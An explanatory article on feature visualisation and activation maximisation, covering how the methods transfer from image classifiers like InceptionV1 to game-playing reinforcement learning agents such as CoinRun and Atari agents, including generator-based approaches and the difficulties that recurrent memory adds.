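# Feature visualisation for recurrent reinforcement learning agents

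## Feature visualisation, and what a recurrent agent is

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks one unit and then searches for, or builds, an input that makes the unit's output as large as possible. If every such input contains a curved line, the unit probably detects curves. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, networks that take one photograph and return a label, and most of what is known about the methods comes from that work.

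Feature visualisation is harder for a game-playing agent with a memory, because the agent receives a stream of frames instead of one photograph, its internal state depends on earlier frames, and its own moves help determine which frame comes next. The visualisation method and the recurrent agent are each well documented, but there is little public evidence on whether an adapted method works. One project seems to have tried it on whole episodes of play, and produced a summary from 2021, a set of slides and an unfinished draft without statistics.

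### Activation maximisation

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the sum to get its own output, called its activation. Training sets the weights. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each channel consists of copies of one unit that apply the same small grid of weights at every position of the image. The network is differentiable, so one can compute how much any activation would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient.

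Training uses gradients to change the weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximisation, the gradient-based form of feature visualisation, freezes the weights and changes the image. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The aim is to find

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program starts from random noise, computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step η in the direction that raises the bracket, and repeats:

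x ← x + η · ∂[ a(x) − λR(x) ] / ∂x

Gradient ascent is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, and the result depends on the step size and on when one stops, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes for the version without a penalty.

There are also several choices for a(x). In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list options including a unit at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer and the score for an output class. If the objective is the probability a classifier assigns to "dog", the optimiser can raise it by reducing the evidence for other classes, without drawing much of a dog. They got better pictures by maximising the raw class score, before it is converted into a probability.

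Optimising an image helps to isolate what a unit responds to. The dataset photographs that excite the unit most mix causes with things that merely accompany them, so a unit that fires for photographs of dogs on lawns may be responding to the lawn. Optimisation separates the two because it draws only what raises the activation. Its weakness is that it usually produces one extreme image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose optimised image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they optimised several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them, some of the new images had no eyes. The unit was responding, more or less, to fur texture. Dataset photographs supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur.

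The recipe fails without a penalty or other help. Even with a carefully tuned step size, it produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, and training constrained the network's behaviour only there. Many patterns outside that part also excite the unit. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small engineered changes that flip a classifier's answer. Network layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones also leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each step copies some of it into the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand the noise.

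Most of the skill in feature visualisation is in removing this noise. The most direct method is to penalise it. R(x) can measure total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, or the program can blur the image slightly after every step, which amounts to penalising higher frequencies more heavily. Both approaches also soften real edges.

Randomly transforming the image reduces the noise. A pattern that excites a unit only when each pixel is in exactly the right place stops working if the image moves sideways by a few pixels, but a picture of a curve still works. The program therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each gradient step, and over many steps it builds up structure that excites the unit despite these changes. The optimiser now maximises the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ. The transformations are small. For Google's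 InceptionV1 classifier (also called GoogLeNet), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by at most 5 per cent, rotated it by at most 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

The Fourier parameterisation leaves the objective alone and changes what the optimiser adjusts. Instead of pixels it adjusts a set of coefficients z, one for each wave in a stack of waves from coarse to fine, and the inverse Fourier transform adds the waves up into an image:

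x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here w boosts the low frequencies. This changes the direction of steepest ascent, but every image remains reachable and the maxima stay where they were. In the new coordinates, a step changes broad shapes quickly and fine grain slowly, so the ascent tends to end at images that contain shapes. It is unclear whether this only speeds up the ascent or also steers it towards different local maxima. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert switched off every other remedy, the noise did seem to diminish, which suggests some steering.

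A learned prior constrains the image most. Researchers first train a generator G, a network that turns a short latent vector z into a realistic image, and then optimise z instead of the pixels to maximise a(G(z)). G rarely produces noise, and the resulting images are the most photorealistic of all, but their realism makes them harder to interpret. If an image shows a dog in a park, the park may come from G and have nothing to do with the unit.

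Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a penalty amounts to a crude probability model of images, with p(x) proportional to exp(−λR(x)), and that the optimised image is the most probable one after reweighting that model by exp(a(x)). On this reading, a smoothness penalty and a trained generator both model which images are probable, but the generator contains far more information about images. This also explains the old complaint that optimised images look unnatural, since in a space of many dimensions the most probable point can look quite unlike a typical sample.

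### What the pictures showed in InceptionV1

These remedies made the pictures good enough to use. Researchers have now visualised every channel of InceptionV1, which was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From the first layer upwards, the pictures show edges and colour contrasts, then curves, then eyes, fur and wheels, and later dog heads and cars.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used such pictures to label units and then read the weights between them. Their main example is a family of curve detectors in a fairly early layer, mixed3b. Each detector responds to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Their inputs are mostly simpler curve and line detectors. In the 5-by-5 grid of weights that connects a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, the positive weights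 lie along the shape of the arc. So at each point of the arc, the unit adds evidence for a small curve tangent to the large one and subtracts evidence for small curves that bend the opposite way.

They call a subnetwork like this, made up of units and the weights between them, a circuit. A larger circuit spans four layers and processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, before a later unit responds to both. In a third circuit, a car detector takes input from window detectors at the top of its field and wheel detectors at the bottom.

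All this depends on the labels being right. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the curve detectors, and feature visualisation is only the first. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors examined one unit, number 379 of the layer, at length. Optimisation produced curves every time, even with a term that rewarded different kinds of image. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and the groups separated cleanly by activation. Artificial arcs drove the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Strong activations are very rare, however. When images are weighted by how much they contribute to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent, and the team attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires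 on noisy images. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had worked out, and its units responded to drawn arcs much as the originals do.

The first picture was right for this family, but confirming that took a great deal of other work. A unit in a later layer, by contrast, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is a case of mixed selectivity (called "polysemantic" in the InceptionV1 literature). A single feature can also be spread over several units, in which case the thing to visualise is a direction, a weighted combination of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding such directions, and found more curve detectors that unit-by-unit inspection had missed. Critics have since questioned how reliable even clean-looking visualisations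 are.

The recipe that worked on InceptionV1 does badly on larger networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that adding more transformations does not keep high frequencies out of the images there. Its method, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency at its average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser adjust only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. The best methods of 2025 and 2026 rely even more on real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in earlier layers to the one produced by real images that excite the unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation. On the classifier ResNet50, a separate network (CLIP) named the right class for 67 per cent of VITAL's class pictures, compared with 13 per cent of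 MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. Zhou and colleagues draw samples from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. In a small blinded study of 100 features, four people rated the clarity of the resulting images at 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, and MACO's at 1.92. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to diffusion models themselves, optimising a latent instead of pixels. These methods do seem to make the images more legible, but they also add to the worry about the dog in the park, because, as Zhou and colleagues concede, a prior over natural images can hide evidence that looks unnatural and still matters to the network.

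### An agent with a memory

Reinforcement learning trains a network to act. At each timestep t the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a video frame, and picks an action; the environment answers with a reward r_t, a number that the designer has attached to outcomes. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. A car that hits a wall gets its penalty at the moment of impact, although the mistake came several decisions earlier. What training tries to increase is the discounted sum of rewards still to come,

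r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

with a factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many agents have two outputs. The policy gives a probability for every available action. The value function gives one number, a prediction of the discounted sum above. Training makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than the value function predicted, and less likely when it led to less. At the same time, training corrects the value function's predictions.

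An agent without memory computes both outputs from o_t alone. A recurrent agent carries a vector from one timestep to the next, its hidden state h_t, and computes the outputs from that:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t)

policy = π(h_t), value = V(h_t)

The function f is a network with the same weights at every timestep. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a small agent of this type, though the only output it describes is the policy. Three convolutional layers and one ordinary layer reduce a frame of 112 by 64 pixels to a list of features. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, combines these features with the previous hidden state. It computes how much of each entry's old value to replace, so an entry can hold steady for a long time or change in a single step. The new hidden state has 128 entries between −1 and 1, and a final layer turns them into probabilities for five movements.

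In their task, which runs in a simulator based on the video game Doom, the agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. Touching one out of turn ends the episode. The agent's field of view covers 90 degrees, so an item it passed a moment ago may now be behind it, and the current frame doesn't show where. Researchers call a task like this partially observable because the best action depends on facts missing from the current observation. An agent that has stored those facts in h_t can do better than one that has to search the room again.

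Training on reward determines what each of the 128 entries holds, and the entries come without labels. Jaunet and colleagues plot every entry over entire episodes and note that the values do not make clear what each entry represents.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents generalise, and its agents are convenient subjects for feature visualisation. The agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava towards a single coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only source of reward. Each observation is a 64 by 64 pixel colour frame centred on the agent, which leaves most of the level out of view. The levels are procedurally generated with random layouts, so memorising a route doesn't help and the agent has to learn to recognise coins, saws and platforms wherever they appear. The value function is unusually easy to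 interpret. Because the reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value is in effect the agent's estimated chance of reaching it, discounted for the time that will take.

A single frame shows where objects are but little about how they move. One version of the game paints the agent's velocity into the top left corner of the frame as two grey squares, and an agent without memory can manage quite well with that. But it still cannot keep track of objects that disappear from view. In one recorded failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while such an agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the saw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. A recurrent agent could have kept information about the saw in its hidden state for those few frames. We would like to use feature visualisation to find out whether a particular agent does this, and in which entries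 of the hidden state.

Optimising raw pixels gives poor results on CoinRun even for agents with no memory, so a generator of game frames is useful. One common kind is the variational autoencoder, which trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a frame (12,288 numbers in CoinRun) and returns a mean and a variance for each entry of a much shorter latent vector z. The program samples z from the normal distributions with these means and variances, and the decoder turns z back into a frame. Training minimises the sum of the difference between the original and reconstructed frames and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term forces z to carry information about the frame. The second, together with the random sampling, packs the latent vectors of all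 frames closely around zero, so that nearby vectors decode to similar frames and a random vector usually decodes to a plausible one. After training, the decoder alone can serve as the generator G.

### One input, or a history

A unit in InceptionV1 is a function of one image. Once the weights are fixed, x settles a(x) completely, and the researcher is free to try any x. An entry of a CoinRun agent's hidden state is a function of everything since the level began:

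h_t = f( … f( f(h_0, o_1), o_2 ) … , o_t )

Suppose one entry records that a saw lies behind the enemy. Its value depends on a sequence of frames, first some with the saw in view and then some with the enemy in front of it, so no single realistic frame can explain it. A hundred frames of CoinRun contain 1,228,800 pixel values, and the gradient has to pass back through a hundred applications of f to reach the first frame.

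The researcher also loses the freedom to try any input. A classifier's output has no effect on the photograph it classifies, but in CoinRun the action at time t moves the agent and so determines much of the frame at t+1. The agent computes that action from h_t, the vector under study. A researcher could construct a sequence of frames in which the agent keeps running right while the scenery scrolls as if it were running left, but the agent will never encounter that sequence in play.

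## Why optimising pixels fails on game-playing agents, and what a learned image generator repairs

A recurrent CoinRun agent poses two problems for feature visualisation. Its hidden state depends on a history of frames, and those frames are small artificial pictures, quite unlike the photographs on which researchers developed activation maximisation. An agent without memory poses only the second problem, so it is the better place to start. The main attempts to visualise features in game-playing agents date from 2018 to 2020, and several failed for reasons unrelated to memory.

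### Clouds of colour on CoinRun

In 2020, researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about two billion timesteps. They left out recurrence to avoid visualising several frames at once. The network takes one 64 by 64 frame, with the agent's velocity drawn in the corner, and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers to produce a value and scores for nine actions. It fails only about one level in 200.

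They also designed the network to be easier to interpret. They used non-overlapping pooling regions to keep checkerboard patterns out of the gradient, and pooled with a smooth function instead of taking the largest value to make the gradient more continuous. They also used 5 convolutional layers instead of the 12 in the original design. This reduction seemed to matter most, because the units that recognise objects then ended up together in the third layer, 2b.

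Activation maximisation still failed. The researchers ran gradient ascent from random noise on the CoinRun network and, for comparison, on InceptionV1. The two networks produced comparable pictures for the first layer, which computes weighted sums of pixels. For layer 2b, the CoinRun network produced only what they called "featureless clouds of color".

They tried many remedies. Random shifts work well on photographs, so they tried larger and smaller ones. (Their comparison pictures already used shifts of up to 8 pixels, an eighth of the frame's width.) Rotation and rescaling suit CoinRun less well, because the game never rotates or rescales its frames. The pictures tended to fill towards the middle with colours such as pure magenta or cyan, in which red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. Penalising the first layer's squared activations shrank these regions but made the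 rest of the picture no easier to read.

Changing the objective didn't help either. The caricature objective takes a reference frame r and maximises the dot product a(x) · a(r), where a is now a vector of activations instead of a single one. This should produce an exaggerated version of r, and is often easy to get working. The researchers also maximised directions instead of single channels, which should have made some difference if the clouds had come from mixed selectivity in the channels.

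Finally, they changed the agent. They retrained it on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites (the small drawings that represent enemies, saws and so on), added noise to the frames, and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images engineered to mislead it. None of these changes noticeably affected the pictures.

### Mixed results on other agents

Results on other agents are less uniform. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released trained agents for 55 Atari games and code that connects them to Lucid, a feature visualisation library. It optimised inputs for two types of agent, deep Q-networks (DQNs) and Rainbow. A DQN computes a Q-value for each action, which predicts the return (the discounted sum of rewards) if the agent takes that action. The agent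 picks the action with the highest Q-value. Rainbow extends DQN and predicts a distribution of possible returns.

Units in the first layer looked like edge detectors, though seemingly never as crisp as those in image classifiers. In higher layers, some pictures were easier to interpret than others. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine that has to surface for air, one optimised input for a Rainbow unit contained objects that blink from frame to frame. This picture was informative, because the patches of real frames that activated the unit most showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen. Another unit's picture was hard to interpret without the real patches, which suggested that the unit responded when the submarine neared the surface. Optimising one of Rainbow's output units produced an image with a recognisable submarine and seabed, but neither raising nor lowering DQN's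 outputs produced anything comparable. For Pong, the pictures contained vertical lines and small blobs reminiscent of balls, but Such and colleagues did not claim to have confirmed what these units detect. They typically showed the first three or four units of a layer, which limits how far they could have selected the good ones, though they tuned some of the penalties by hand.

The clearest success with plain pixel optimisation comes from a drone simulator. Luo, Green and colleagues trained a memoryless policy to steer a drone into cubes by choosing between left, forward and right, in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018). They used gradient ascent to find the image that maximises the probability of each action. For a policy that collected nearly every cube, the three images showed something blocking the view on the left, in the middle and on the right.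 For a barely trained policy, they showed noise, which shows that the procedure does not produce cubes by itself. For a third policy, which had learned never to turn left, only the "right" image made sense.

The drone task is very easy to visualise, though. A nearby cube fills a large part of the view, and there are only three outputs, each with an obvious correct picture. Atari games are harder. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to optimise frames directly for a DQN and got images far from any state of the game. Total variation penalties, blurring, random shifts, rotations, rescaling and cropping all gave similarly bad results. Pixel optimisation seems to work tolerably well for layers near the input and for scenes with one large object, but poorly for outputs that depend on several small objects.

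### Shortcuts and diversity

The CoinRun researchers think optimising pixels failed because playing CoinRun well takes very little visual ability. A network can recognise a coin or a saw from a small configuration of pixels, and this shortcut is reliable as long as every image comes from the game. Gradient ascent soon produces images unlike the game's, and on those the shortcut behaves unpredictably. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal give a similar explanation for Atari agents, whose features they say are not complex enough to reconstruct a meaningful frame from.

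Some of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, fits this account. In one frame, ten combinations of channel and position accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total attribution to the value, as one would expect if a few pixels are enough to identify an object. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background once appeared next to a wall, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one timestep, apparently because the network mistook the shape for a coin. Another time, the network mistook the agent, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a saw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent.

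The failure of the varied sprites is harder to explain, because new drawings should have made fixed pixel patterns much less useful. The researchers say that simple shortcuts are still enough to solve the modified game. This may well be true, but they did not isolate the shortcuts and test it.

They also proposed the more general diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops features people can interpret at some level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The rationale for the "only if" half is that a network that can succeed by memorising its training data need not learn general features, and people find it hard to interpret features that are not general. The "if" half is looser, since a feature also has to be useful for the task. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects, and the interpretable features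 the researchers found detected objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixtures of object combinations that were hard to decipher.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two researchers then rated eight features of every agent, without being told how many levels it was trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its influence on the value made sense. In the table, the second column gives averages over the two agents, and the third gives averages over both agents and both raters. The last column shows the lowest and highest of the four ratings.

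| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, so the second column measures generalisation. An agent trained on only 100 levels appeared to have memorised how many timesteps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background. The ratings rise steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels, roughly where agents start to complete nearly all new levels.

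However, the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could also have guessed the number of levels from the agent's value graph, which is smoother when the agent has memorised its levels. Because the work was tedious, they stopped once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. The researchers call the results illustrative and the hypothesis still highly unproven.

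This experiment also does not directly explain the clouds of colour. The raters judged features from real frames and attributions, without optimised images, and the agent trained on the full range of levels still produced clouds. To link the two, the researchers suggest that the gradient passes through the early layers on its way to the pixels, so a lack of diversity in simple visual patterns would spoil the optimised images for every later layer, including layers whose own features are fine.

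Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated robot arms to reach for a red target. For some agents, they changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at every timestep. They then applied activation maximisation with random shifts, rescaling and blurring. The agents trained with randomisation had higher-contrast edge detectors in the first layer and, in the second, detectors that resembled the red target with a blue-green surround. The other agents' filters were simpler and more colourful. On the harder of the two reaching tasks, agents developed structured filters even without randomisation. This supports the suggestion, which the CoinRun researchers also make, that how much diversity is enough may depend on the task.

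But even with randomised visuals, the images for the value and the policy remained "largely uninterpretable". The agents were recurrent, and Dai and colleagues set the hidden state to zero when making these images, so the images show how an agent with an empty memory responds to a single frame. A unit with an uninformative image can still matter. One first-layer filter had an almost black image, yet switching it off reduced an agent's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

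### Real frames as a fallback

Dataset examples worked on CoinRun where optimisation had not. The researchers sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and recorded the activations in layer 2b. They arranged these in a matrix A with one row for every position in every frame and one column for each of the layer's 32 channels, and factorised it approximately:

A ≈ W H, with every entry of W and H at least zero

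Each row of H is one direction, and the matching column of W gives that direction's strength at each position of each frame. The frame patches where the strength is greatest show what the direction responds to. W and H come from non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers, so directions can add to each other but not cancel out. In practice, most of the directions were close to single channels.

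The researchers could label detectors for coins, saws, the left and right ends of platforms, boxes and moving characters among 16 directions. They gave a few directions double labels, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen", which suggests mixed selectivity. This is likely in CoinRun because the agent is always in the centre of the frame and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner, so one channel can detect unrelated features in different places. The researchers therefore also chose the frame with the strongest activation separately for each position. This showed that the coin detector also responded to the velocity square when the agent was running right at full speed.

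Real frames bring back the problem of distinguishing what activates a direction from what merely appears alongside it. The frames that most strongly activate one direction, which the researchers labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", all contain saws, but during play the direction often responds to platforms when no saw is visible. Saws may just activate it most strongly. When the researchers edited the weights to remove a direction they had identified as a saw detector, the agent collided with saws far more often, so that label was at least partly right.

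### A generator trained around the agent

A learned generator is more constrained than free pixels but less constrained than a set of recorded frames. It can produce situations that nobody recorded, but it cannot easily produce clouds of colour. Rupprecht and colleagues built a generative model of Atari frames the year after Such and colleagues suggested it as the next thing to try.

Their generator is a modified variational autoencoder. The encoder f turns a state s, the agent's input, into means and variances for a latent vector with 100 entries, and the decoder g turns a sample back into a reconstruction ŝ. They trained it for each agent on 10,000 frames of that agent's play, with one action in ten chosen at random for variety. This took about four hours on one graphics card. The loss has three terms:

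L(s) = L_p(s) + η·L_a(s) + λ·KL( f(s), N(0, I) )

with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. The last term is the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other two depend on the agent.

L_p is the reconstruction error, weighted pixel by pixel:

L_p(s) = Σ_i w_i·(ŝ_i − s_i)², where w_i = |∂π/∂s_i| / Σ_j |∂π/∂s_j|

The weight w_i is large where a small change in the pixel would change the agent's policy a lot. In Pong, for example, the whole game depends on a tiny ball. Suppose it covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame. An ordinary autoencoder gives those pixels less than a thousandth of the total weight, so it can leave the ball out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and in practice it does. If the agent's sensitivity concentrates on the ball, leaving it out increases the weighted error much more. In Seaquest, the weights did concentrate on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

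The weights come from guided backpropagation, which computes sensitivities by working back through the layers and dropping negative contributions. Such methods have a poor record of explaining what a network does. Rupprecht and colleagues are aware of this and use the weights only to decide where the generator should put the most detail.

L_a compares what the agent computes from the original and from the reconstruction:

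L_a(s) = ‖ A(s) − A(ŝ) ‖²

Here A(s) is the agent's output, for instance its list of Q-values. A reconstruction can look fine to a person but contain a slight distortion that changes the agent's output. This term penalises that change directly, which discourages the adversarial patterns that spoil optimisation in pixel space.

To find out how much each term contributes, the researchers used the generator to encode and decode every frame as the agents played, and gave the agents only the reconstructions. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

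| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| All three terms | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the plain autoencoder turns a winning agent into a losing one. The weights recover 12 of the 22 lost points, and the agent term recovers the other 10. The Q*bert result is much less encouraging, since the agent still loses more than half its score with the full method. Those reconstructions are missing something the agent relies on, so any picture the Q*bert generator produces is suspect. The results also cover only three games and include no measure of spread.

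This is a good test of a generator, better than checking whether the frames look right, but it covers only frames that occur in play. Optimisation searches for extreme latent vectors, and a generator that reconstructs ordinary frames faithfully may perform much worse on them.

### Searching the latent space

With the generator trained, the optimiser adjusts the latent distribution x = (μ, σ) instead of the pixels. It minimises

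E(x) = T( π(g(x, z)) ) + α·KL( x, N(0, I) )

where z is random noise for sampling from x. T is the target function, and the second term keeps x in the region that the decoder saw in training. Each step computes the agent's output on the decoded frame and passes the gradient back through the agent and then through the decoder.

The simplest target is a single action. To find frames in which the agent strongly favours moving left, one sets T to minus the Q-value of "left". More interesting targets combine all the Q-values q_1, …, q_m. Let

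M(q) = Σ_i q_i·exp(β·q_i) / Σ_k exp(β·q_k)

M is a soft maximum, a differentiable function that gets closer to the highest Q-value as β increases. The soft minimum is −M(−q). Minimising the soft maximum finds frames in which even the best action has a low Q-value, and maximising the soft minimum finds frames in which even the worst action has a high one. Maximising the difference between the two finds critical moments, when one action is very good and another very bad. In the game Kung Fu Master, this last target produced a player with low health and enemies on both sides.

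All these targets are outputs of the agent, so the frames show what the agent values but not which internal units detect it. The same method would work for a hidden unit, with T set to minus the unit's activation.

The generated frames are far more legible than those made by optimising pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues used the same settings for about 50 Atari games, and their supplement shows four random samples for each game rather than the best ones. But some of that quality doesn't depend on the agent. For Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game, the generator produced reasonable frames even though the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy. In the drone simulator, by contrast, an untrained policy gave noise. Researchers could at least tell from the noise that there was nothing to find, which they can't do when a generator makes the frames look reasonable anyway.

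In Seaquest, the method did find a real flaw. Whichever action's value the optimiser maximised, many of the frames had a nearly empty oxygen meter. An agent that low on oxygen has to go up, so these frames should have been rare for every action except "up". The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play and found that it died mostly of suffocation.

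The observed deaths confirm that the agent mismanages its oxygen, but they also suggest another explanation for the generated pictures. If an agent often runs out of oxygen, its recorded frames often show an empty meter, and a generator trained on those frames will draw empty meters whatever the target. Comparing the optimised frames with random samples from the generator would have helped to show whether the empty meters came from the optimisation or the training data. It is also unclear how much the optimisation added. Such and colleagues noticed by watching videos that agents trained with three other learning algorithms dived to the bottom in Seaquest and shot fish until their air ran out. Rupprecht and colleagues accept that one could find the flaw by looking through the 10,000 training frames, but looking at a handful of generated ones is much quicker.

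Their most careful test used a driving simulator. They trained an agent in a world where pedestrians cross the road only at traffic lights or when no car is coming, and then searched for states in which the agent expected a low return. The frames contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had never learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to a second world, where people walk into the road looking at their phones, the agent ran over pedestrians.

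Here the pictures led to a correct prediction, which is more than most work of this kind offers. But the inference rests on something missing from the pictures, and its absence could have more than one cause. Near-collisions would have been rare in the sensible world, so the generator had little chance to learn to draw them. The weights w_i also give little detail to anything the agent ignores. The generator might therefore have failed to draw a dangerous pedestrian even for an agent that did recognise the danger. We know from the second world how this agent behaves, but we can't estimate from a single case how often such a gap in the pictures would mislead.

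The researchers also checked whether the generator replays its training data. For the driving agent, they compared each generated frame with the closest training frame and counted the pixels that differed by at least 25 per cent. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed. Of the samples, 99 per cent differed in more than a tenth of their pixels, 73 per cent in more than a fifth and 16 per cent in more than three tenths. So the frames are not copies, but a pixel count can't distinguish a new traffic situation from a blurred version of an old one. A Seaquest example is more persuasive because the training frame with the closest score on the same target showed the submarine in a similar predicament, but with the enemies in different places.

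### Why a stack of frames is not a memory

Rupprecht's driving agents take several frames at once, eight in one set of experiments and four in the other. Most Atari agents of the period do too, usually a stack of the four latest frames in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. The frames are stacked because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. From two positions of the ball in Pong, a network can compute the ball's velocity.

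It is tempting to regard this as a short memory, and in a loose sense it is. But mathematically the agent is still a function of one input:

policy = π(o_(t−3), o_(t−2), o_(t−1), o_t)

The network carries nothing forward from one timestep to the next. A saw that disappeared three frames ago is still in the stack, but one that disappeared five frames ago is gone, and the agent cannot keep it for longer because the stack has a fixed length. A recurrent agent has no such fixed limit on how long it can retain information.

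Feature visualisation is considerably simpler for an agent that takes a stack of frames than for a recurrent one. A stack of four greyscale frames is an image with four channels, 28,224 numbers in all. The optimiser adjusts them together, and the gradient passes through the agent once. There is no initial hidden state to choose and no chain of repeated applications of f. The generator draws the whole stack at once, so the later frames don't have to follow from what the agent would have done after the earlier ones. Rupprecht and colleagues print only the first frame of each stack for the eight-frame driving agent, so readers cannot check whether the cars move plausibly.

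An optimised stack of frames can contain movement, as with the blinking objects in Seaquest. But the networks seem to make limited use of the older frames. Such and colleagues found that, in the agents trained by gradient methods, the first layer's weights were larger for the current frame than for the past ones.

### Work since 2020

It is unclear whether anyone has since got pixel optimisation to work well on a game-playing agent. Newer methods for image classifiers, such as matching the activations that real images produce, might work better on game frames than the 2020 remedies, but that would need testing. Most later research on agents has taken other approaches.

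One line of work kept the generator. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) starts from a real state, changes a latent vector by gradient descent, and uses a generator to draw a changed state from that vector. The aim is to produce a counterfactual, a similar situation in which the agent would act differently. The result is easier to judge than a frame that begins as random noise, because a person can compare it with the real state and see what changed.

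Many other studies rely on attribution, which highlights parts of an existing frame. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses it to show which parts of the camera image influence a racing agent's steering, and *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to compare five agents in procedurally generated environments. Sparse autoencoders, already used on other networks, are now used on agents too. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to an agent's internal vectors and checks the resulting features against concepts people defined in advance, without constructing any inputs.

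*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) avoids gradient ascent by changing the network. It replaces the usual non-linear function in each layer with a product of two weighted sums, (u·x)(v·x), where x is a patch of the layer's input. Any linear combination of the layer's outputs is then a quadratic form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Among all patches of a fixed length, the eigenvector of Q with the largest eigenvalue maximises this expression. The patch that activation maximisation searches for can therefore be computed directly and exactly, and the result doesn't depend on a random start or a step size.

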